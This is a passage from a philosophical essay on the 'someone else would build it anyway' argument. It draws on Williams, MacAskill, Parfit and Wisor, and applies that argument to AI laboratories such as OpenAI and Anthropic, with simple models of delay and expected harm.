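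Utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with people's happiness or welfare, would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. The other candidate's zeal makes this partly a worse-builder argument, but Williams's objection would apply even if the two candidates were equally keen. He thinks utilitarians ignore the idea that a person has a special responsibility for his own actions, which he does not have for anyone else's. For a consequentialist, failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it, and it makes no difference in itself whether George or somebody else develops the weapon. Premise 4 also relies on the assumption that it doesn't matter in itself who acts.

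Williams's objection concerns integrity, by which he means that a person's actions come from his own deepest convictions. We could drop many of our projects without much trouble, but we build our lives around a few, which he calls commitments. Suppose that George's opposition to chemical weapons is a commitment. The utilitarian asks him to count it as one satisfaction among many, and to set it aside because the plans of the laboratory and the other candidate mean that taking the job produces the best total. If the other candidate had been lazy instead of zealous, the utilitarian might have asked George to refuse. Williams finds it absurd to demand that a man give up what his life is about whenever other people's plans change the total.

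Williams thinks it would miss the point for a utilitarian to include George's unhappiness in the calculation. George would be unhappy because he believed he had done wrong. If the utilitarian is right, he hasn't, so the utilitarian should regard his distress as irrational and give it little weight. Williams also distrusts appeals to remote side effects, and suspects that some would convince nobody if they were not "used to deliver the respectable moral answer". That seems a fair criticism of part of Glover's list. The scientist could plausibly do something more useful, but the refusal of one unknown chemist seems less likely to improve the morals of science.

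Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George, but he does not think integrity should always decide the matter. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right here, though he thinks this is much less obvious than utilitarians believe.

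Glover replied that people can overrule their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by animal experiments may consider their medical value and decide that his first reaction was excessive. Glover also distinguished between admiring a person and approving of what he does. If Jim refused because he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would admire his reluctance to kill but think it was too strong. We would be less impressed if he refused because he had read Bernard Williams's article and wanted to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die.

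The objection also applies only to people who have the relevant convictions. A chemist who has never minded chemical weapons gives up nothing by taking the job, so integrity can show at most that it would be wrong for George. People who use the replacement argument usually think the technology is dangerous, but that is different from having built their lives around opposing it. If anything, Hinton built his life around neural networks, so integrity in Williams's sense might have been a reason for him to continue.

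### Subtracting the replacement

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the clearest defence of the no-difference idea in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). In his view, the difference you make in a job is what you do minus what your replacement would have done. If a doctor working for a charity saves ten lives a week, and the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor makes a difference of one life a week.

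MacAskill applies the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could earn more as an engineer at a petrochemical company than in any other career, and would give much of her salary to charity. The company's carbon emissions harm everybody in the world a little. But the job is competitive, so someone else will take it if Sophie refuses, and there is no reason to expect that person to emit less. Since Sophie cares about the climate, she might even emit less than they would. Nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill says that every one of the world's worst-off people, if well informed, would want her to take it.

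He gives two conditions under which the harm done in a career stops counting against it in this way. One is that no supposed victim is worse off than if someone else had taken the job, as with the carbon emissions. He compares this with Jim, who saves nineteen people by shooting a man who would have died anyway.

The other condition covers jobs in which the replacement would have harmed different people. A trader who speculates in wheat can make prices less stable and so hurt some of the world's poor, while another trader would have made different trades. MacAskill thinks it can still be better to take such a job if the trader foresees the harm but does not intend it. If she does less harm than her replacement would have, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, she is like someone who bombs a munitions factory knowing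 that civilians nearby will die, and the good she does must then be much greater than the harm, so saving 101 civilians would not justify killing 100.

MacAskill supports this with two historical cases. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation has to explain why we admire Schindler. Friedrich Engels, who hated capitalism, worked for a family firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill sees this as a sign of great integrity, because Engels did what his convictions required even though he found the job repellent.

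The examples of Schindler and Engels count against a ban on working for bad organisations, but they don't show that making no difference makes the work permissible. Schindler is admired because he did not do what his replacement would have done. If he had run the factories just as well and kept the money, he would have made no difference. The same is true of Engels without his payments to Marx. For MacAskill, someone else's willingness to do the job only removes an objection to taking it, and the positive reason comes from the donations. A builder who says "someone else will" but spends the salary on themselves lacks that positive reason.

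MacAskill does not extend his defence to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard or child trafficker. He says that a morally sensitive person would be very unlikely to bring herself to do such a job, and that if she did, she would find it harder to persuade others to give and might discredit the whole idea. He also thinks reprehensible careers face other kinds of strong objections that do not apply to merely controversial ones.

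His conditions may not supply those objections. Suppose Sophie is one of two killers who could take a contract, the victim will die tomorrow whichever of them takes it, and Sophie would give the fee to charity. If she does it, the victim is no worse off and other people are better off, so she meets the first condition. She intends the death, but MacAskill considers intention only in the second condition, and he treats meeting either condition as enough. He could require that the worker never intend the harm, but then he would have to explain why Jim, who also shoots a man on purpose, is an exception.

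His treatment of integrity has a similar difficulty. MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George. But he says a climate campaigner's refusal to work for an oil company can rest on a mistake, because what she really cares about is the climate, and she could help it more by taking the job and donating her pay. George presumably opposes chemical weapons because he cares about the people they would kill, and taking the job would slow the research. If the campaigner's refusal rests on a mistake, it is hard to see why George's doesn't.

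### Which careers a builder's resembles

MacAskill considers the arms industry controversial rather than reprehensible, so he would probably say the same of building dangerous machines. That alone would not make the work permissible, because a controversial career still has to meet one of his conditions.

Whether it can do so depends partly on the person's role. Long queues for jobs at a laboratory are good evidence that the laboratory will fill a post that one applicant turns down, but not that another laboratory would build the machine if this one closed. An ordinary employee can therefore use MacAskill's argument more easily than a founder can.

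Even for employees, the subtraction can show that taking the job adds harm. MacAskill says that if a charity selects its staff well, a replacement will be slightly worse at the job, which is why his doctor still saves one extra life a week. If the job is to speed up the development of a dangerous machine, and the laboratory also selects well, the person it hires will do slightly more harm than the next applicant would have, because she is slightly better at the job. She could avoid this by working below her ability, as Schindler did, but few people join leading laboratories intending to do that.

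The call-centre programmer meets the first condition if another contractor would have delivered the same software to the same client on the same day, because the staff would be no worse off. If his version arrives six months sooner, or replaces people in a different office, he has to rely on the second condition and argue that the job losses are only a side effect. That is difficult because the client is paying him to make the staff unnecessary, even though he may not want anyone to suffer.

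Most builders probably don't intend machines to take control from humanity, so they can call succession an unintended risk. But the second condition also requires the benefit to be much greater than the harm, and no amount of donated salary comes close to outweighing the loss of humanity's future. The builder can't appeal to the benefits of the machine itself, because he has already said somebody else would build it. He has to go back to the first condition and claim that the danger would be just as great, and come just as soon, without him.

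### Harm that people do together

With MacAskill's method, we assess one person's choice at a time and take everyone else's as given. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a case where this seems to go badly wrong. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Since the other also fired, neither shooter made him die any sooner. If we look only at what each act changed, neither harmed him, so by premise 4 both acted permissibly.

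Derek Parfit, who taught philosophy at Oxford, called this conclusion absurd. He proposed that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The people responsible are the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all choosing otherwise. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders. The victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire played no part in the killing.

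Suppose ten laboratories are each certain to finish the same dangerous machine this year. None makes a difference alone, because the harm would be prevented only if all ten stopped, so on Parfit's principle all ten act wrongly. Parfit's principle avoids a strange implication of premise 4, that a laboratory with no rivals would act wrongly but would become innocent as soon as a second one decided to build the same machine.

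The principle still permits some people to act because the harm is coming anyway. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should do it and that X alone is the murderer. A builder's claim to be in Y's position is convincing only if he achieves some good that he could not achieve otherwise, and if he would not have built the machine had the danger not already existed. Rotblat showed that he met the second condition by leaving when the German threat disappeared. If two laboratories each build only because the other is building, neither can claim to be in Y's position. Either could stop both of them by visibly stopping first, so premise 1 is false for both.

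Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unpublished draft that he described as very rough, he wrote of his earlier view, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He now said that the two gunmen act wrongly together but not individually. Both can be true, just as a group can be strong even though each member is weak. But this was a claim about what people ought to do if they knew all the relevant facts, and he treated blame separately. If each gunman meant to kill and didn't know about the other, each is as guilty as a murderer, because only luck made his bullet unnecessary.

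The remaining gunman, who knows that the other is about to fire, is the one who resembles a person using the replacement argument. In Parfit's view, if the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each made a difference at that point by making the other more likely to shoot. If they made no agreement, but there is any chance that the other will hold back, each should hold back as long as he loses nothing by it, since this can't make things worse and might save the man's life. If there is no such chance, the consequences give neither of them a reason not to shoot, but Parfit says that they may still deserve blame, depending on their motives.

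Philosophers went on arguing about this question. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) cites a paper by Ben Eggleston subtitled "A Refutation of Jackson". The subtitle refers to Frank Jackson, and Parfit said his draft owed much to Jackson's work.

Even on the later view, the builder has to be sure that refusing would achieve nothing, and high stakes make it hard to be sure enough. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives the example of an American voter with a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a presidential election. With about 200 million Americans, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. Parfit wrote that when the stakes are very high, "no chance, however small, should be ignored". If succession would harm eight billion people, a one-in-100-million chance of preventing it by refusing is worth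 as much as sparing 80 people for certain. The same arithmetic gives weight to any tiny chance that joining a laboratory would make its machine safer, so it does not always support refusing.

### When nine teams leave

The ten teams from the delay model show how separate choices differ from a joint one. With all ten at work, the expected wait is a year, and if one leaves while the others stay, it grows by 41 days. If nine teams each made this calculation, their answers would add up to about a year. But if all nine left together, the remaining team would take ten years on average, a delay of nine years.

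| Teams remaining | Expected wait | Delay added by the latest departure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | none |
| 9 | 1.11 years | 41 days |
| 8 | 1.25 years | 51 days |
| 7 | 1.43 years | 65 days |
| 6 | 1.67 years | 87 days |
| 5 | 2 years | 122 days |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 183 days |
| 3 | 3.33 years | 304 days |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.67 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 5 years |

If a team leaves and its nine rivals carry on regardless, it delays the machine by only 41 days. Dividing the nine years equally among nine teams would wrongly credit it with a year's delay. Parfit shows why counting equal shares is a mistake. Suppose that a hundred trapped miners will live if four people stand on a platform, and four people are already willing. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If you counted an equal share of the miners as yours, you would credit yourself with twenty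 lives for joining and only ten for going elsewhere. But the four would save the miners without you, so joining would save no one and the ten other people would die.

So the builder is right about the 41 days, but he is wrong to stop there, at least if he could influence the other teams. Parfit held in 1984 that a person can do the best thing available to him alone and still not do what he ought. He should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better, and if he can persuade its members, he should. Here each of the nine teams could truthfully say that leaving would gain 41 days, but that figure omits the other eight years they could gain by leaving together.

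Now suppose that delay is good, and that each team that leaves loses something worth half a year of delay. No team will leave on its own, because it would gain only 41 days of delay and lose the equivalent of about 183. Yet if nine left together, they would gain nine years and lose the equivalent of four and a half. Once six teams had left, each of the next three would have good reason to leave whatever the others did, since even the first of them would add 304 days. This is the kind of spiral Glover described, though in real life nobody would know the rates and losses well enough to say when it begins.

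A team that stays because it correctly expects the others to stay may therefore be making the best choice it can by itself. But its defence depends on premise 3, that no agreement or persuasion would change what the others do. If that premise is false, a delay of up to nine years was possible, and the fact that quitting alone would have gained only 41 days is a poor excuse for not trying to persuade the others or reach an agreement.

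### Taking part

Suppose, though, that the builder has tried, and that nobody else will leave. Parfit's later view gives him no reason to refuse except a tiny chance of being wrong. Many people would still feel that he shouldn't help, because they think it is wrong to take part in a wrong even if it would happen without you. This is usually what they mean by complicity. For example, we consider a getaway driver just as much a party to the robbery even if the gang could easily have found someone else to drive.

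Glover calls a version of this idea the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that an ordinary brave person refuses to take part in lies, even if they come into the world and rule it without his help. The principle is more moderate than an absolute prohibition, because helping to produce an outcome is wrong only if the outcome is bad. But it also matters whether I am the one who produces it.

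Glover rejects this principle. He thinks that people who follow it may keep their hands clean at other people's expense. He illustrates this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a wicked old woman lies in a lake of fire and her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her to be pulled out too, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion. The onion breaks and she falls back in.

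The charge that caring about clean hands is selfish works well against Jim, whose refusal would mean nineteen more deaths. It works much less well when the machine would arrive at the same time and do the same harm whether or not the scientist helps. His refusal then harms nobody else, so a consequentialist can call it pointless but not selfish. The charge is therefore weakest when "it makes no difference" is most true, and it grows stronger only as whoever would replace him becomes more dangerous.

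Glover also objects that the principle assumes it is worse to do harm than to deliberately let it happen, which he doubts. But in the no-difference case, the person who refuses couldn't have prevented the harm, so even someone who thinks failing to prevent a harm is just as bad as causing it has no reason to blame them.

If taking part matters morally at all, the builder has some reason to refuse, and only his own interests and those of his dependants weigh against that reason. Those interests may outweigh it for George, who has no other job and whose children are suffering, but they seldom would for a well-known researcher with several other offers.

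Colleagues in one laboratory share a plan, and each one's work is useful mainly because of what the others do. Rival laboratories share no plan and are trying to beat each other. If complicity requires a shared aim, a researcher is complicit in the machine her own laboratory builds but not in a rival's. This requirement doesn't help her much, because the complaint is about the machine she helped build, and a rival's willingness to build another doesn't answer it. It does help someone who published a general method decades earlier and had no part in any plan to build something dangerous.

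Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos is a good test of these views because it changed so little. Glover remarks that Solzhenitsyn's example did great good in Russia, so a consequentialist can easily approve of it. Rotblat, by contrast, was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and the bomb was ready within eight months. A consequentialist can still admire his character and agree that he was free to go. But to reject premise 4, one must also say that the colleagues who stayed, knowing that the Germans had given up and that the work would continue without them, did something wrong. Many people who admire Rotblat would hesitate to say that about all of them. This suggests that they see taking part as a real reason against doing the work, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

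## Building it because the next builder would be worse

If other reasons can outweigh the reason against taking part in a harmful project, an obvious candidate is that somebody worse would otherwise do the work. In *The moral problem of worse actors*, the philosopher Scott Wisor (2014) complained that other philosophers mostly used such cases to support their positions in older debates, and he tried to work out what a person facing this choice should do.

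### Only one can do it

Wisor's problem involves two agents. A is at least as moral as the average person, and B is less so. A is considering an act that she ought not to do, other things being equal. B intends to do it if A doesn't, and the consequences would then be much worse. A can easily and reliably foresee B's intention and how much worse the result would be. Only one agent can do the act at any given time.

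One of his examples is Captain Responsible, who has orders to raid a distant village that he thinks poses no grave threat. If he refuses, Captain Reckless will lead the raid. Responsible expects a handful of deaths if he leads it and hundreds if Reckless does. The raid needs only one leader, so by going he prevents Reckless from leading it.

Wisor also gives the real case of Talisman Oil, a Canadian company that around 2000 owned part of an oil consortium in Sudan, whose government used the revenue to fight a civil war. Under heavy pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to ONGC, an Indian company. According to Wisor, ONGC was less sensitive to such pressure and less likely to improve the consortium's treatment of workers and the environment. Canada, which had regularly pressed Sudan over human rights, lost influence. Only one company could own the stake, so Talisman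 had kept ONGC out for as long as it stayed.

The last condition excludes many cases, because Wisor's problem arises only if A can block the worse agent by doing the same thing herself. He sets aside cases in which harms add up, as when several dealers sell weapons into the same war and each sale arms more people. He also sets aside cases in which any of hundreds of companies could spoil a river by dumping waste in it.

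One of his examples may fail this blocking condition. He supposes that the United States stops selling arms to an abusive government and that Russia steps in. If the government wants a fixed number of aircraft, one seller does replace the other, but if it will buy all it can get, American sales add to Russian ones. Wisor calls this perhaps his weakest example, though his reason is that nobody knows how much a seller can influence its customer.

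### The weapon and the broken finger

Two simple views would resolve the problem, and Wisor tests each with an extreme case. An absolute deontologist holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Suppose that George, the unemployed chemist, refuses the weapons job, and the person who takes it develops a weapon that kills hundreds of millions of people. If George could easily have foreseen those deaths, it is hard to believe a theory that gives them no weight in his choice.

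Wisor argues against absolute consequentialism by imagining a commander ordered to massacre 1,000 innocent villagers. If he refuses, his second in command will kill the same 1,000 people and also break somebody else's finger. Absolute consequentialism would oblige the commander to lead the massacre to spare the finger, and Wisor thinks this is enough to refute the view.

For readers who think a broken finger is too trivial to count, he changes the case in a footnote so that the second in command would kill one more person. This is a harder case than he suggests, because the extra victim has as strong a claim to be saved as any of the nineteen captives whom Jim could save by shooting the twentieth. Many people would still deny that the commander has to lead the massacre, but it no longer seems absurd to say that he does.

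The case against the deontologist depends on George knowing what will happen. A real chemist could not easily foresee that turning down a job would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. So the example shows that known consequences have to count, but it gives much less support to a builder who only suspects that a rival's machine would be catastrophic.

### Permissible but still objectionable

Wisor takes a position between these two views. The worse B's version would be compared with A's, the easier A's action is to justify, and if the difference is large enough, she may even be obliged to act. But what she does remains "morally objectionable", because the original reason against it keeps some of its weight. He contrasts this with self-defence, because an attacker has forfeited the right not to be harmed and Captain Responsible's victims have not.

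He makes an exception for the most horrendous acts. He says no serious morality can require a decent person to do these, so the prospect of a worse person doing them can at most make them permissible. He doesn't say exactly which acts he means. A researcher who thought her machine might end human control of the future could reasonably count building it among them, and then the worse-builder form of the argument could never show that she ought to build it.

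Because the act is still objectionable, it brings extra duties. One concerns integrity, which for Wisor means being faithful to all of one's important commitments, including George's commitment to feeding his family. George can keep his integrity if he takes the job reluctantly, but not if he then collects promotions and ever larger bonuses for his productivity and moves to an even worse manufacturer. Similarly, we should doubt an oil company that signs contracts with one abusive government after another and each time says that an unnamed competitor would be worse. This suggests that an AI laboratory has to make the argument again for every new model, and that the argument becomes less believable with repetition.

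Wisor thinks the agent should also say publicly that the act is bad and that she would prefer that nobody did it, because this gives others a standard to judge her by later. He disagrees with Glover, who thought it might be better not to make public that such an argument had succeeded.

Then she has to limit the harm done by her own work and her colleagues', and push for rules that would stop everyone. If the state outlawed chemical weapons, George would no longer have to wonder about the next applicant. Finally, she owes compensation. George might give part of his salary to organisations that help survivors of war. A company that leaves for moral reasons may also owe something, though less, to the people its successor harms, while a company that never entered owes them nothing. Leaving therefore doesn't necessarily free a builder from responsibility for having taken part.

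The main merit of these duties is probably that they make the argument harder to misuse, since someone who only wants an excuse is unlikely to condemn their own work and pay its victims. But Wisor admits that he has not said how large the difference between the two agents must be, or how much compensation is enough, so a company could make a small effort on each duty and claim to have met his terms.

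Wisor also considers the objection that nobody can be certain what a rival will do. He thinks we should give worse actors less weight as our uncertainty grows, instead of ignoring them. Suppose the United States wants to stop funding an abusive government, but there is a 40% chance that another backer will take its place and let promising peace talks collapse. Wisor would still give that possibility some weight, because the war might then go on for decades. Whether that is enough to justify continuing the funding depends on how much worse the other backer would be. At 40%, it would have to do more than two and a half times as much harm as the United States before continuing the funding reduced the expected harm.

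Another objection is that if my conduct is permissible because somebody worse exists, I have a reason to want somebody worse to exist. A large arms exporter could excuse its own sales by encouraging others to enter the market. Wisor doubts this would be a severe problem, because people already use the excuse and the duties he proposes should make such situations rarer. He mentions that opponents of abolishing the British slave trade predicted that other nations would take it over. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied in part that they wouldn't, because the French were busy with a rebellion in the Caribbean and other countries lacked the capital. He also asked how such a great evil could ever end if each nation waited for all the others to agree.

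Wisor's answer is only partly reassuring. Telling people that an excuse is sometimes valid could do harm even if they already use it dishonestly. The duties he describes would help if people carried them out, but those who would deliberately encourage a worse competitor are the least likely to do so.

### When the rival builds anyway

The blocking condition is important enough to quantify. Suppose my version of a machine does harm h = 60 and a rival's version does H = 100. If I refrain, the rival builds with probability q = 0.9. If I build, then with probability b I stop a rival who would otherwise have built.

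If I refrain, the expected harm is q × H, or 90. If I build, I do 60 units of harm for certain, and the rival may still build too. Assuming the harms add up, the expected total is h + (1 − b) × q × H. Building therefore does less expected harm only when h is less than b × q × H. Here, 60 must be less than 90b, so b must exceed about 0.67.

| Chance that my building stops the rival (b) | Expected harm if I build | Difference from refraining | How many times worse the rival's version must be to justify building |
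|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −30 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 78 | −12 | 1.4 |
| 0.67 | 90 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 105 | +15 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 141 | +51 | 11.1 |
| 0 | 150 | +60 | no number is enough |

Wisor's cases are in the top row. But a builder can be right that she is more careful and that her rival is 90% likely to go ahead, and still make things worse by building. At b = 0.5, she adds 15 units of expected harm, even though her machine is much safer than her rival's.

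For the call-centre programmer, b may be close to 1, since the client needs only one program. It is probably much lower for a general-purpose machine that many customers want and several companies can sell. b can even be negative, if my work gives the rival ideas or a reason to hurry. In that case my project fails the test however safe my version is, because even a harmless one would raise the expected harm.

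The assumption that harms add up is not always right. A second program can't put a clerk out of work if the first already has, and humanity can lose control of its future only once. Suppose my machine has a 6% chance of causing succession, the rival's has a 10% chance, and the two risks are independent. The threshold for b falls only slightly, from 0.67 to about 0.65. But if the chances are 60% and 100%, it drops to about 0.17, because a second dangerous machine adds little risk when the first is almost sure to cause succession. This helps explain why the worse-builder form of the argument appeals most to people who think worst of their rivals, and their conclusion depends heavily on whether they are right about those rivals.

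### A counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later became public in a court case between them. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

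This is a brief statement of the worse-builder form. Altman stated premise 1, that AI would come anyway, and most of premise 3, that nobody could prevent it. He didn't say in that email why Google would be worse, or how getting there first would stop Google from building its own. If the first such machine gave its owner the power to hold back everyone else, b would be roughly the chance of winning and then using that power. Otherwise, Google would still build its own, and there would be two such machines.

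OpenAI came out of this exchange. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said that human-level AI was hard to predict, and that when it came within reach it would be important to have a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". It did not mention Google or argue that AI was inevitable. OpenAI would be a non-profit and would encourage its researchers to publish, and its funders had committed $1 billion.

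OpenAI did not replace any existing AI developer when it launched. Fortune (2015) reported at the time that much AI research was already under way inside companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, and at universities with close commercial ties. On the afternoon of the launch, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by organisations they knew well. A group that far behind can't stop its rivals just by opening a laboratory.

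OpenAI could still have slowed its rivals by hiring their staff. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, came from Google, and Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind, Google's AI company, was preparing huge counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. Google had to replace each researcher who left for OpenAI, but it could afford to, and OpenAI was also publishing work that Google could use. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump.

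In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that a laboratory that did its research in the open but couldn't seriously compete with Google "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Musk called this "exactly right". He thought OpenAI could hope to match Google only by joining forces with Tesla, and that even then its chance of being a counterweight was small, though not zero.

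A counterweight might restrain a rival without stopping it, so Musk's estimate isn't quite an estimate of b. Still, two people close to the project thought OpenAI had little power over Google and might be helping it. They concluded that OpenAI needed far more money, which would also have made it a far more capable builder, and neither proposed closing it. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI came closer to addressing the problem by promising to stop competing with a careful project that was about to succeed first.

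### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a different reason for building them. Several of its founders had worked at OpenAI on the team that trained GPT-3, an early large language model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives research as the main reason for building. Some dangers may appear only in systems that are close to human level, and some methods of making models safer work only on large ones. The company also wants to learn how these methods change as models grow. It expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need to experiment on them to prove it. It argues that paying to use another company's model would not be enough, because researchers also need to study a model's internal workings and train it in different ways.

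If this reasoning is right, Anthropic's research could be worth having even if every rival carried on as before. But the company also explicitly compares itself with worse builders. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that Anthropic is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this a "calculated bet" and argues that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier rather than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

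Several companies can be at the frontier of AI at once, though the phrase about ceding ground suggests that only one side can hold it. Anthropic doesn't claim that its presence keeps anybody else away. The word "regardless" applies only to whether powerful AI will come, and a new laboratory might still affect how soon.

Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023, when it wrote that it must make every effort to keep research motivated by safety from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is some evidence that the company was willing to give up an early lead. In the example's terms, it kept h down by not advancing what the public could use.

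Critics doubt that this restraint lasted. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. According to the critic, they later released models that they themselves described as advancing the frontier, starting with Claude 3 Opus, without clearly admitting a change of policy. These are one opponent's allegations, and they describe an impression rather than a promise. But the plan always had a tension, since a company that needs frontier models for its research can't stay far behind the frontier.

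Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, objects that Anthropic does not discuss how its actions will affect other laboratories or why they would pay attention to its safety work. This is slightly too harsh, because the company does suggest that safety methods that make models more valuable may encourage other developers to invest in them. His stronger objection is that founders, funders and employees will all face enormous incentives to go faster, and that a claim that they will resist needs a long defence. Anthropic did concede that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but it was referring to its forecast of rapid progress, not its judgment of when to hold back.

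### Who decides which builder is worse

In Wisor's problem, A really is the better agent and knows how much harm B would do. Real builders have to estimate that harm and judge their own character as well as their rival's.

OpenAI's founders had set out to be better than Google, but less than two years after the launch they suspected each other of wanting too much power. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with absolute control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people or better). They reminded him that he feared a dictatorship by Demis Hassabis,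 the head of DeepMind. They said they feared this too, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email they told Altman that they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a power struggle, according to Fortune (2023). He later wrote that he had intended OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and that it had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". By November 2023 he had his own competitor, Grok. Google had now faced OpenAI, then Anthropic with a team that had built GPT-3, then Musk again, and none of the earlier builders had stopped. Wisor worried that people might deliberately encourage worse actors to excuse themselves. No such encouragement was needed here, because a company founded to be the better builder could itself become the worse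 builder that others cited as a reason to start another.

Sympathetic outsiders also found it hard to judge a new builder. In December 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, welcomed OpenAI. Its *OpenAI and other news* (2015) expressed optimism that OpenAI would produce promising research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a note added in November 2021, the writer called this misleading, because he had felt "cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and had written only from the optimism. Experts' public praise is weak evidence about a new builder if they keep their doubts to themselves.

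It is also unclear what "worse" should mean. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin asking, a few days after OpenAI's launch, "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" He noted that some of OpenAI's backers were known for libertarian views that the public might not share. A builder could be more careful than its rivals about accidents but less willing to share power or profits. Whether it is the better builder depends on which matters more, and the people who will live with the machine may disagree with its makers about that.

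Even honest founders will tend to overestimate themselves, for much the same reason that the unilateralist's curse arises. Suppose ten groups consider starting a laboratory, and all of them would be exactly as careful as the existing companies. Each group misjudges how careful it would be, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group believes it would be safer than the existing companies is above 99.9%. So we should expect somebody to found a company on that belief whether or not it is true, and the founders' sincerity is very little evidence that it is.

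A comparison by people with nothing to gain would be more credible. Employees who concluded that their laboratory was no better than its competitors and ought to close could lose their jobs, and those who own shares could also lose a great deal of money. For a similar reason, Wisor recommends clear public standards that would let outsiders check whether an institution is better than the next in line. In the 2015 email, Altman said that the new project would obviously support all regulation, but in June he suggested waiting until it was under way before releasing a letter about regulation that he had been planning. Wisor thinks potential builders also have a duty to work for rules, so that duty would already have applied to Altman.

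### Influence without blocking

Even if a careful builder fails to stop its rivals, it might make their machines less dangerous. This is a better argument for the companies than the claim that they keep worse builders out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that commercial success allows the company to do research on frontier models and gives it more influence on policy and industry norms. Anthropic's 2023 document also said that if AI safety proved close to impossible, the company's role would be to provide the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

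To add influence to the example, let b be zero, so that the rival is as likely to build as before, but suppose that the example I set and my research reduce the harm of its machine by r. Building is then better if q × r is greater than h, so r must exceed about 67. The rival's harm would have to fall from 100 to about 33, which is a lot to expect from influence over a competitor.

If there are five such rivals and the same influence reaches all of them, each rival's harm has to fall by only a little over 13. All five can adopt a good safety test or a better way of training models, whereas blocking one company would leave the other four. In a crowded industry, influencing rivals is therefore a much more promising defence than replacing one.

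This reasoning covers only influence that the company could not have had without building. Anthropic's argument about access to large models is a serious one for research, but it is less convincing for policy, since scientists can also advise governments from universities, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. When a company warns against its own product, people may listen more closely because it has money to lose, but they may also suspect it of advertising how powerful the product is.

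A company's influence on its rivals can also do harm. Rivals can adopt its other discoveries as well as its safety methods, as DeepMind did when it used OpenAI's algorithm. Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish research whose purpose is to make models more capable, which should reduce this problem. But competitors can still learn from a successful product what is possible and what customers will pay for. If that makes each of the five rivals' machines 5 units more harmful, safety work has to reduce the harm of each by more than 18 units, instead of 13, before the company does any good by building.

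Commercial success is also hard to interpret as evidence of a company's motives. A company that wants influence and a company that wants money will both try to sell a great deal, so we can't tell which it is from its revenue or its talk of safety. It would be more informative to know which practices its rivals adopted because of it, and whether they would have adopted them from a laboratory with nothing to sell.

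## How fear of a rival produces a race

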